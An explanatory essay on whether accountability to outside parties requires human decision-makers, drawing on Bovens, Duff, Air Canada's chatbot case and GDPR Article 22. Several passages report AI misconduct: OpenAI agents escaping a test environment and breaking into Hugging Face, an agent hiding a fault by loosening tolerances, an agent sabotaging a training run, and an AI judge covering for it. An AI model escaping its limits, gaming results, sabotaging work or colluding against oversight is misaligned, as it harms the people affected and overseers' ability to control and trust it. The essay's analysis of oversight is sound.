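# External accountability as a reason to reserve decisions to humans

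## What it means to answer to an outside party

A computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision", according to a sentence usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training page. It is a short form of a more general rule, the accountability criterion, that a decision should stay with a human if somebody will have to justify it to a party outside the organisation that makes it, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or the person affected. The criterion matters in practice because banks, employers and public agencies already let software make or shape such decisions. Rival criteria sort decisions by the harm a mistake would do, or by whether anyone could notice the mistake and undo it.

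Nobody can now inspect the original IBM page. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, pieced together its history from Twitter posts. He believes that a user called bumblebike first shared a photograph of it in February 2017. The same user confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979 and reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archive, where a member of staff searched several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. Accounts of who found the page also differ. Wareing describes someone going through their father's work papers, while *A Computer Can Never Be Held Accountable* (2025), an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, attributes the photograph to a former IBM employee. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*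 (2025), an article on IBM's own website, nevertheless opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The photograph is fair evidence that somebody at IBM once taught this, but poor evidence that it was ever IBM policy.

The sentence is missing a step between its premise, which is about what can happen to a computer, and its conclusion, which is about who may decide. The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. That assumption is disputed, and no one can dispute it properly until "accountable" has a definite meaning.

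### The parts of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, so the ruler was calling his subjects to account. Today it is mostly the subjects who call rulers to account, and the word has grown vague. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, likened it to a dustbin of good intentions. He proposed a narrow definition that AI researchers have since borrowed widely. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

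Under this definition, the actor must be obliged to give an account, either formally (a summons from a court) or informally (a press conference that a minister cannot decently avoid). An organisation that freely chooses what to tell and when is therefore doing public relations. The account must also go to a particular forum. Publishing data makes an organisation transparent, but perhaps nobody will ever examine the data, so Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability.

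Once the forum has the account, it must be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It then passes judgment, for example by approving the annual accounts or publicly condemning an official. The forum needs standards by which to judge conduct, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes those standards a separate, necessary element of the accountability relation.

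Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks they are not, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being called to account from merely passing on information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not be formal. Fines and dismissals count, as do a ruined reputation and an ombudsman's critical report that leads a parliament to act. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees with Bovens and uses the Magna Carta of 1215 as an illustration. Clause 61 provided for a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress. The barons also had the power to enforce the charter by arms, without which the king could have listened to the complaint and done nothing.

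All of this happens after the fact, but some of its effect comes earlier. Bovens observes that many actors foresee a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a survey of the concept across several fields, reports that social psychologists define accountability as the expectation that someone, often a superior, may ask a person to justify what they think or do. A loan officer who expects a complaint may check the payslips twice and write a fuller note for the file. Such care is part of how accountability works, but it is awkward for the question of reserving decisions to humans because it depends on the actor being able to expect questioning and care about it.

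### Explanation, justification, blame and liability

Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify a decision. According to Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts. "The clerk disliked her accent" may be a true explanation of a loan refusal, but it doesn't justify the refusal. "Her income would not cover the repayments" may be a good justification even if the clerk never looked at her income.

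Answering for something also differs from being to blame for it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), explains the difference with a damaged car. You come home to find your parked car badly dented, and I tell you that I drove into it. You should not blame me yet, but I am answerable for the damage, so you can expect an explanation and could fairly criticise me if I walked off without giving one. If I swerved because a small boy ran into the road, I have a justification, because I did the right thing. If my steering failed although I had looked after the car conscientiously, I have an excuse. Either answer averts blame while admitting that I did the damage. If I swerved to save a snail, or had neglected the steering for years, my answer fails and you may blame me. I could also deny responsibility altogether by showing that someone else was driving,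 or that an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious at the wheel.

A person can be legally liable (exposed to conviction, a fine or damages) without being blameworthy. English law can convict someone of letting polluting matter into controlled water even if they could not reasonably have known it was happening, which Duff thinks is unjust. A person can also be answerable without being blameworthy. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer for it in court once the prosecution proves the sale, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. In work with machines, a person can also become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame or liability for a system over which they had little control.

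The accountability criterion is also limited to answering to outside parties. Robert Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, distinguishes internal accountability, owed to those who delegated power, from external accountability, owed to those whom the power affects. A chief executive answers internally to the board, and the board to the stockholders. The World Bank answers internally to the rich states that fund it, though arguably it should also answer to poor farmers in developing countries. An organisation that serves one group well may still fail the other, as Keohane (2002) pointed out in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, and outsiders can really hold insiders to account only if they can penalise them. Mulgan (2000), in *'Accountability'*, warned that stretching the word to cover an organisation's internal affairs may weaken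 the external scrutiny that made the word useful.

In this criterion, "external" means outside the organisation, which differs slightly from Keohane's usage. It covers official bodies as well as affected people. A court or a bank regulator, for example, did not delegate power to the bank and does not suffer from its decisions, but it is outside the bank and can require it to account for them.

### A refused loan

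Suppose a self-employed courier applies for a loan to replace her van, and the bank turns her down after a credit model gives her a low score. The philosopher Trystan Goetze discusses a similar case in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. If a human adviser refuses the loan, the applicant can ask for the adviser's reasons, challenge them as flawed or biased, and take the matter to a supervisor or a regulator. If a computer refuses it, she may be unable to raise a fact that the system doesn't collect, and it may be unclear whom to petition. Goetze also concedes that a simple lending rule could work in essentially the same way whether a person or a program applies it. In that case, any difference a human makes has to come from something other than the rule.

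It also helps that the stakes are moderate. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, considers the stakes of AI lending decisions relatively low, since at worst borrowers default and the lender goes to court. But that is the worst case for the lender, and it leaves out the harm to an applicant, such as a courier who can't get a van.

Several forums might ask the bank about the refusal. Their exact rights vary by country, but their questions differ in kind.

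| Forum | What it may ask | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Why did you refuse me? Were the facts about me right? What would have changed the result? | A complaint, a request for a fresh look, a move to another bank |
| An ombudsman | Did the bank treat this applicant fairly and keep to its own procedure? | A finding and a proposed remedy, which many ombudsmen cannot enforce |
| A court | Did the refusal break the law, for instance by discriminating? | Damages, or an order to the bank |
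| A financial regulator | Does the bank's lending meet the rules across all its applicants, and who is in charge of it? | A fine, or a demand for changes |
| Consumer groups and the press | Whom does the bank turn away, and is there a pattern? | Bad publicity, pressure on the regulator |

The courier's bank manager, internal auditors and board may also ask questions, but accountability to them is internal, so the criterion does not apply.

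The problem of many eyes, as Bovens calls it, is that each forum wants different information and applies different standards. A bank might satisfy the regulator by showing that its model predicts defaults well and treats groups evenly, and still have no useful information for the courier, whose irregular income the model misread. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the information sufficient to start a review from the information sufficient to overturn the decision. The courier might need only a sign that the bank had her income wrong to start a review, but she would probably need proof that the correct figure meets the bank's own rule to overturn the refusal.

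She also depends on what records the bank kept. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, add that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A forum can also ask for an answer and not get one. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) looks at how affected people challenge AI systems. It treats their demands as attempts to act as a forum, which the organisation may meet, bargain down, deflect or refuse.

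### Degrees of delegation and readings of the criterion

How much of the courier's refusal was the machine's doing? There are roughly four possibilities.

- **AI informs.** The system summarises her accounts and flags late payments. A loan officer weighs them and decides.
- **AI recommends.** The system proposes a refusal, which the officer accepts or rejects.
- **AI decides subject to review.** The system's refusal stands unless a person changes it, perhaps in a routine check or after she complains.
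- **AI decides alone.** No person looks at her case at any point, although people chose the model and set the score below which it refuses.

An organisation's chart will not always show whether an AI recommends or decides. If an officer has half a minute per file and accepts every proposal, the AI recommends on paper but decides in practice. The answer therefore depends largely on whether there is meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result.

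The accountability criterion comes in three strengths. On the strong reading, which takes the IBM sentence literally, a human must make any decision that somebody will have to justify to an outside party. The bank could let AI inform or recommend a decision, but the officer would have to actually make it. AI decisions subject to human review are a hard case, because it is unclear whether a reviewer who lets a refusal stand has made that decision.

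The middle reading requires a named human who is able to answer for the decision. That person might be the bank's head of lending, who never saw the courier's application but can give reasons for the refusal, take questions and suffer the consequences if the reasons are bad. How much this requires depends on what "able" means. If it means only that the regulator has her name and can fine her, AI may decide alone. But if she must be able to say why this particular applicant was a bad risk, she needs much more from the system than a score.

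The weak reading requires some person or organisation to answer for the decision, and the bank itself can fill that role. Most Western countries accept that an organisation can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law. Bovens notes that courts and regulators often pursue the organisation directly because they then don't have to work out which official did what. In Kun's account of accountable AI, which also fits this reading, the forum questions a responsible person or company about the AI, and its sanctions lead to changes in the system. The weak reading therefore lets the bank automate the refusal entirely, so long as the bank cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the computer.

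People who appeal to accountability seldom say which of these readings they mean. Suppose a bank automates its loan refusals and has a competent head of lending appear before the regulator. The bank breaks the rule on the strong reading and satisfies it on the weak one. On the middle reading, whether it complies depends on what she can tell the courier.

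## Whether answering for a decision requires having made it

Written out in full, the argument behind the IBM sentence has five lines.

1. Somebody must justify certain decisions to an outside party.
2. Only an agent that can give reasons and bear consequences can do this.
3. An AI system cannot.
4. So a human must answer for these decisions.
5. So a human must make them.

Line 3 is open to dispute, because language models produce fluent reasons on request, though whether those count as the reasons for a decision is a separate problem. But today's systems have no money, licence or liberty that a court could take away, so we can grant line 3 for now. Line 4 already goes slightly too far, because the first three lines rule out only the AI system, and a company could still answer for the decision.

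The larger gap is between lines 4 and 5. A mother may have to answer to a neighbour for a window her son broke, even though she didn't break it herself. The argument therefore needs an assumption that the IBM sentence leaves unstated, which is that whoever answers for a decision must have made it. Of the three readings of the accountability criterion, only the strong one depends on this authorship premise in full. The middle reading needs at most a less demanding version, in which the named human knows enough about the decision to defend it, and the weak reading doesn't depend on the premise at all.

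### Employers, an airline and an AI company

People do answer for decisions they did not make, so the authorship premise is false as a description of practice. In common-law countries, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product although nobody decided to make that item defective, and the European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly counts software as a product. Besides settling who pays, these rules require the company to answer the injured customer's questions. A minister must also answer questions in parliament about an official's mistake, even though the minister pays nothing.

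Air Canada tried to escape this pattern. As Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts, Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt asked British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, for the $880 difference.

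Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In a passage that the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) reproduces, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal person responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

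In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 because, the legal publisher Mondaq reports, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The law firm Lerners lists the tribunal's five findings: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, Moffatt's reliance on it, and a loss. None of these depends on which person decided what the chatbot would tell Moffatt, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but Sookman regards it as reaffirming a well-established principle.

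A defender of the authorship premise could point out that somebody at Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on the website, which is the kind of choice that matters in negligence law. But if choosing to deploy a system counts as making every decision it then produces, the premise no longer reserves any decisions to humans. A bank that automated all its loan refusals would count as having made each one. To support the strong reading, the premise has to mean that whoever answers for a decision made that particular decision, and nobody at the airline had done so in Moffatt's case.

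California's suit against OpenAI raises the same issue on a far larger scale. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes that no human directed each step but that human choices defined the episode. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, with a hundred placeholders for parties the state may identify later. The state's lawyers reject talk of "rogue" AI and say the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed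 environment. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* for the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Bonta told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but all the steps that Bovens describes are visible, and the company is the actor in each. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In late September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information. As for consequences, Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated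 Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Unlike Air Canada in its argument about its chatbot, OpenAI was defending its own conduct.

A forum can also single out an individual. Florida's separate suit over the dangers of ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Associated Press). Presumably no one bringing the suit thinks he wrote the chatbot's replies.

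Still, the California case shows that someone who didn't make a decision may answer for it poorly. The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Even if OpenAI cooperated fully, it would have trouble answering, because by its own account it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It could study the logs, but no employee could explain from memory why the agents chose that target.

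### The responsibility gap

Perhaps the authorship premise is better read as a claim about fairness, that nobody should have to answer for something they neither chose nor could foresee. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued along these lines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls it, and control requires knowing roughly what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and one day leaves a passenger stuck on an upper floor. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that stranded him, and the operator couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve the blame, so society must either give them up, which he thought unrealistic, or live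 with a responsibility gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a stricter conclusion. He holds that using autonomous weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone whom we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers can say that they warned of the risk, or that the weapon learned to act in ways they did not program. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Punishing the weapon makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thus adopts the strong reading of the accountability criterion and gives an argument for the authorship premise.

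The size of the gap depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to answer for it. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the agents' exact route into Hugging Face, but Bonta argues that an attack of this kind was predictable. A person who deploys a machine known to be unpredictable knows the most important fact about it. Similarly, under English law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the damage it does, even if she never expected that particular harm.

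The gap is also mainly in blame. As Duff's car example showed, people can be answerable or liable without being blameworthy, so a bank can accept liability for all its model's refusals before it knows what they will be. That is enough for the courier, who wants a reason and perhaps a review, but not for Sparrow's case. After a massacre, many people want a court to convict whoever was guilty, and compensation from a defence ministry would not satisfy them.

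### Organisations that answer, and gaps worth keeping

Christian List offers a different way to fill the gap. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit argued that an organisation can itself be a responsible agent. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. Well-run organisations meet these conditions through their procedures, and their decisions can differ from what their members would decide.

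Suppose a three-person committee considers the courier's loan, and the bank's rule is to refuse it only if her income is too irregular and her debts are too high.

| | Income too irregular? | Debts too high? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two factual questions and then applies the rule, the bank refuses the loan, although two of the three members would have granted it. The bank can give a coherent reason for the refusal, but if the courier asks the members one by one, most will tell her they disagree with the refusal. List and Pettit take cases with this structure to show that groups can hold judgements that their individual members do not. So even without AI, the party that answers for a decision may not be a human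 who made it.

List extended the comparison to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to another party. The first option would make line 3 of the argument false. The second leaves line 3 intact but denies that whoever answers for a decision must have made it. A company has assets to lose and a future to protect, and its managers usually care about both, so a fine can still hold it to account even if, as a sceptic might say, it feels nothing and answers only through its employees.

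John Danaher questions the assumption that every responsibility gap needs filling. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he points out that some choices involve a serious moral loss whichever option one takes. Choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed is arguably an example. People can pretend that such a choice was easy, make it themselves and live with the burden, or pass both the choice and the burden to somebody else. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine may do less harm, provided that we accept the resulting responsibility gap.

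This is a plausible point about the doctor's peace of mind, but it is less helpful to the family of the patient who didn't get the bed. They may accept that the choice was tragic and still want to know whether the hospital followed a defensible rule. Most decisions under the accountability criterion also aren't tragic. For example, if the courier can repay the loan, nobody suffers a tragic loss when the bank lends to her.

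### Sanctions that work in advance

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a more practical case for linking the decision-maker to the consequences. He considers an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic so that the run finishes, which would hide a fault that matters to the science. A human scientist tempted by the same shortcut may hold back because it could later hurt her career or professional standing. The agent has neither, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a failure, that prospect gives it no personal stake when it chooses. DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this situation, in which the people and institutions around the system bear the consequences and the component that selected the action bears none.

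An agent might well predict the consequences of its act. For example, it could foresee that a looser tolerance will conceal a modelling error and choose that tolerance anyway, if its task rewards finishing the run. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might care about penalties, but he doubts that building in this concern would make them safer. A system that valued its own survival or reputation might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

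DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that we don't make autopilots accountable either, and that holding the firm liable is enough. He thinks liability gives a firm reasons to prevent harm, but a later judgment against the firm can't stop the agent from submitting the bad run. The firm must therefore turn its liability into controls that operate beforehand. He suggests having one process propose a change and another review it, with a gate that holds sensitive actions for separate approval and an auditor who looks for drift over time. He allows the approver to be a human or an independent system, so although his premise is close to the authorship premise, he doesn't conclude that a human must decide.

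One risk of using an AI reviewer is that it may make the same errors as the AI it reviews. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic in which one agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. This risk is a good reason to want a reviewer with different dispositions, and a human is an obvious candidate, but the reason would hold even if no outside party ever asked for an account.

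In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Masley rejects the complaint that nobody can hold a computer accountable. He argues that people who make it mean that nobody can punish a computer socially, but punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and often a clumsy one. An operator can record everything a computer does, rewrite it after an error and replace every copy at once, whereas it would be monstrous to do the same to employees. His main example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company, one of whose cars ran over a cat in San Francisco. He guesses that human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's cars over the same distance, and many of them drive off before anyone can read the number plate.

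Later events gave his example some support. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations, including one in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the company then withdrew from highways in all its markets. No regulator could correct thousands of human drivers so quickly. But the regulator dealt with the company, so the episode supports the weak reading of the criterion and doesn't show that anyone held the cars accountable.

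Another problem is that only the operator can reprogram the machine, and outsiders have to trust that it has done so properly. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada had admitted before Moffatt sued that the chatbot used "misleading words", and had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but it still refused the refund. Masley would presumably count the update as holding the chatbot to account, and it may well have protected later customers. But Moffatt was the one owed an answer, and got the money only by going to the tribunal.

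Masley can still answer DeBardeleben that if testing makes a car careful before it reaches the road, the car doesn't also need to fear punishment. The disagreement then depends on how well tests predict behaviour in untested situations. Driving is repetitive, so a fleet soon encounters most of the situations it will ever face. An agent with broad access and an open-ended task is much harder to test, and OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation.

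### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror could one day be the defendant, so she decides under a rule that might apply to her, and the defendant is judged by an equal. An AI system can't stand trial for burglary, so even a perfectly accurate AI jury would lack something that matters. This defence of human deciders doesn't depend on humans being more accurate than machines, and they expect arguments that do to weaken as technology improves.

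The reversal may be unlikely in practice. A prosperous judge runs little risk of being tried for stealing food, and a loan officer with a secure salary may never need to explain an irregular income. The argument is strongest where the state punishes people and weaker for commercial decisions about people, which companies have long made through committees and fixed rules.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument also isn't really about accountability. Their central case is the jury, but jurors in common-law countries usually give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody may punish them for reaching the wrong one. By Bovens's definition, jurors are hardly accountable at all. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, criminal verdicts should stay with humans because of equality between the judge and the judged. The strong reading would then give the correct result for juries, but for the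 wrong reason.

### When agents delegate to agents

In the cases so far, the organisation has used a single system. But the courier's bank might use an agent that hires a second agent to verify her income, and the second might pay a third to read her bank statements. Suppose the third agent mistakes her quiet winter months for a loss of work. She has dealt only with the bank and does not know that the second and third agents exist.

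*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that each agent in such a chain answer to the one that hired it for the whole task, including any parts it passed on. An agent could not excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The bank's agent would claim against the second agent, which would claim against the third. This is vicarious liability in a new setting, and it would let an agent be held responsible for a mistake it didn't make.

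This arrangement is harder to maintain in long chains of delegation. Each agent may carry out any instruction that breaks no firm rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents before anyone questions it. The person at the start can't reasonably inspect every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to prevent what they call an accountability vacuum. These are points, fixed in advance by contract, at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades.

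The first option conflicts with line 3 of the argument, since an agent with nothing to lose can't insure anybody. The proposal partly addresses this by having an agent deposit a stake before starting work, which it could forfeit after a dispute. But somebody has to supply the stake. Unless the law lets agents own property, an agent that accepts liability does so on behalf of some person or company, and a claimant needs to know which one.

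The second option brings a human back at certain points, though not necessarily to make the decision. If the third agent stops because the statements look ambiguous, a loan officer might read them and decide the case herself, or she might just click to let the chain continue. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without thinking, and suggest interrupting people only at uncertain or critical steps.

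Reasons for a decision are harder to pass up a chain of delegation than liability is. In the proposal, an agent reports on its subcontractor in a signed summary. The sample summary lists a sub-task as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and five GPU-hours used. A permanent record would also show who delegated what to whom. The courier could use these to find out which company to pursue, but not why an agent concluded that she had stopped working. The bank could compensate her fully, but it could explain its decision only if the agents had also kept the evidence and the rule they applied.

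### The parts that need a human decider

Someone can answer for a decision without having made it, so the authorship premise fails for the first part of accountability. Employers, airlines and AI companies all answer for decisions they did not individually make. The premise mostly fails for consequences too, since a tribunal can make a company pay whether an employee or a chatbot made the mistake. Sparrow's case is the exception, because fining an organisation is no substitute for convicting a guilty person.

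Giving reasons and answering questions only partly depend on having made the decision. The bank's head of lending can justify refusing the courier a loan under the bank's rules without having made that decision, just as a lawyer can defend a client's contract that she didn't draft. But the head of lending can't give a first-hand account of what drove the decision. The applicant in Goetze's essay on the Blog of the APA could ask the adviser who turned her down for that account. A human who made the decision is therefore useful to a forum as a witness, though an imperfect one, since people are often wrong about their own motives. How far an explanation from the system could replace this testimony depends on how faithfully it describes what drove the system's decision.

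The care that people take because they expect questions is most closely tied to the person deciding. A bank that fears its regulator may test its model better, which helps thousands of applicants at once. But only someone deciding the courier's case can notice the odd winter months, imagine having to defend the refusal, and call her before signing it. This part of the argument rests on the empirical claim that people who expect to answer for a decision do take such trouble.

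## Article 22 of the GDPR and the limit on solely automated decisions

European law has a rule that looks much like the strong reading of the accountability criterion. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article also lists three situations in which an organisation may automate such a decision, provided that the person has safeguards. Without these exceptions, a bank would need a human to refuse the courier's loan.

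### The courier's loan under Article 22

Whether Article 22 allows a decision depends on five questions, taken in order.

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?
4. Does an exception apply, because the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented?
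5. Has the organisation provided the safeguards that go with the exception?

Article 22 does not apply to the decision if the answer to any of the first three questions is "no". If all three answers are "yes", the organisation may not automate the decision unless an exception applies.

The bank's refusal is plainly a decision, and it is about a person because the courier is a sole trader. If she had set up a company and applied in its name, she might have had no protection, since the GDPR doesn't cover data about companies as such.

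Whether a loan decision is solely automated depends on how the bank has arranged the work. If a loan officer reads the model's summary and makes up her own mind, it isn't. If nobody looks at the file before the bank refuses the loan, the decision is solely automated, even if the bank promises a human review to anyone who complains.

The refusal may have no legal effect, since the courier had no legal right to a loan, but it does affect her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles and guide their interpretation, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, asked whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether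 it excludes people. An automated choice of which van advertisement to show her would not normally have a significant enough effect.

The bank therefore needs an exception, and the obvious one is for decisions necessary for a contract. It can't sensibly lend without assessing her, but it also has to show that it needs to automate the decision, which is harder. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so the exception fails if the bank could achieve the same end by less intrusive means. It did accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A large online lender could argue the same, but a credit union with forty applications a week would struggle to.

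The other exceptions are less likely to help the bank. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and the courier's consent is hardly free if refusing it means she can't apply. A national law could authorise the decision, but the bank would have to find one that does.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the courier obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She could then explain that her income always drops in winter. The Working Party expected the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new the courier supplies. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to legislators, although recital 71 suggests that the safeguards should always include human intervention.

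### When a human's involvement is meaningful

The Working Party said that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output and has no real influence on the result. It rejected the literal reading, under which one click by a clerk would be enough to take a decision out of this category, and warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". For human involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told organisations to record how far humans take part in a decision and at what stage, which gives regulators a record to check.

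The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, advised in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation and consider other factors. In a 2025 consultation, the Dutch data protection authority pointed to working conditions, since time pressure or a confusing screen can make a competent person's review worthless.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the Article 22 test to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence about the reviewers,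 as well as evidence that a review took place.

For the courier's bank, this means an inspector could ask whether the loan officer sees the bank statements or only the score, how long she has for each file, and whether she needs permission to lend to someone with a low score. The inspector might also count how often she disagrees with the model, but that figure is hard to interpret. An officer who never disagrees in ten thousand cases is probably approving the model's decisions without reviewing them, but a low rate could also mean that the model is good and that she checks it properly.

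### A credit score can be the decision

These tests assume that one organisation both runs the model and makes the decision. In consumer credit, a specialist agency often calculates the score and sells it to the lender. The agency can say that it makes no decision, and the lender can say that its own staff made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

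A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete any errors. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against the agency, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

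The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. It also pointed out that if the score were treated as mere preparation, OQ could not get the details from the agency, which would have made no decision, or from the lender, which didn't have them.

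The judgment thus places the duty to answer for an outcome on the party that can explain it. It also reverses the authorship premise. SCHUFA had not refused anyone a loan, but the Court treated the agency as having made a decision because it could explain the outcome and had in effect determined it.

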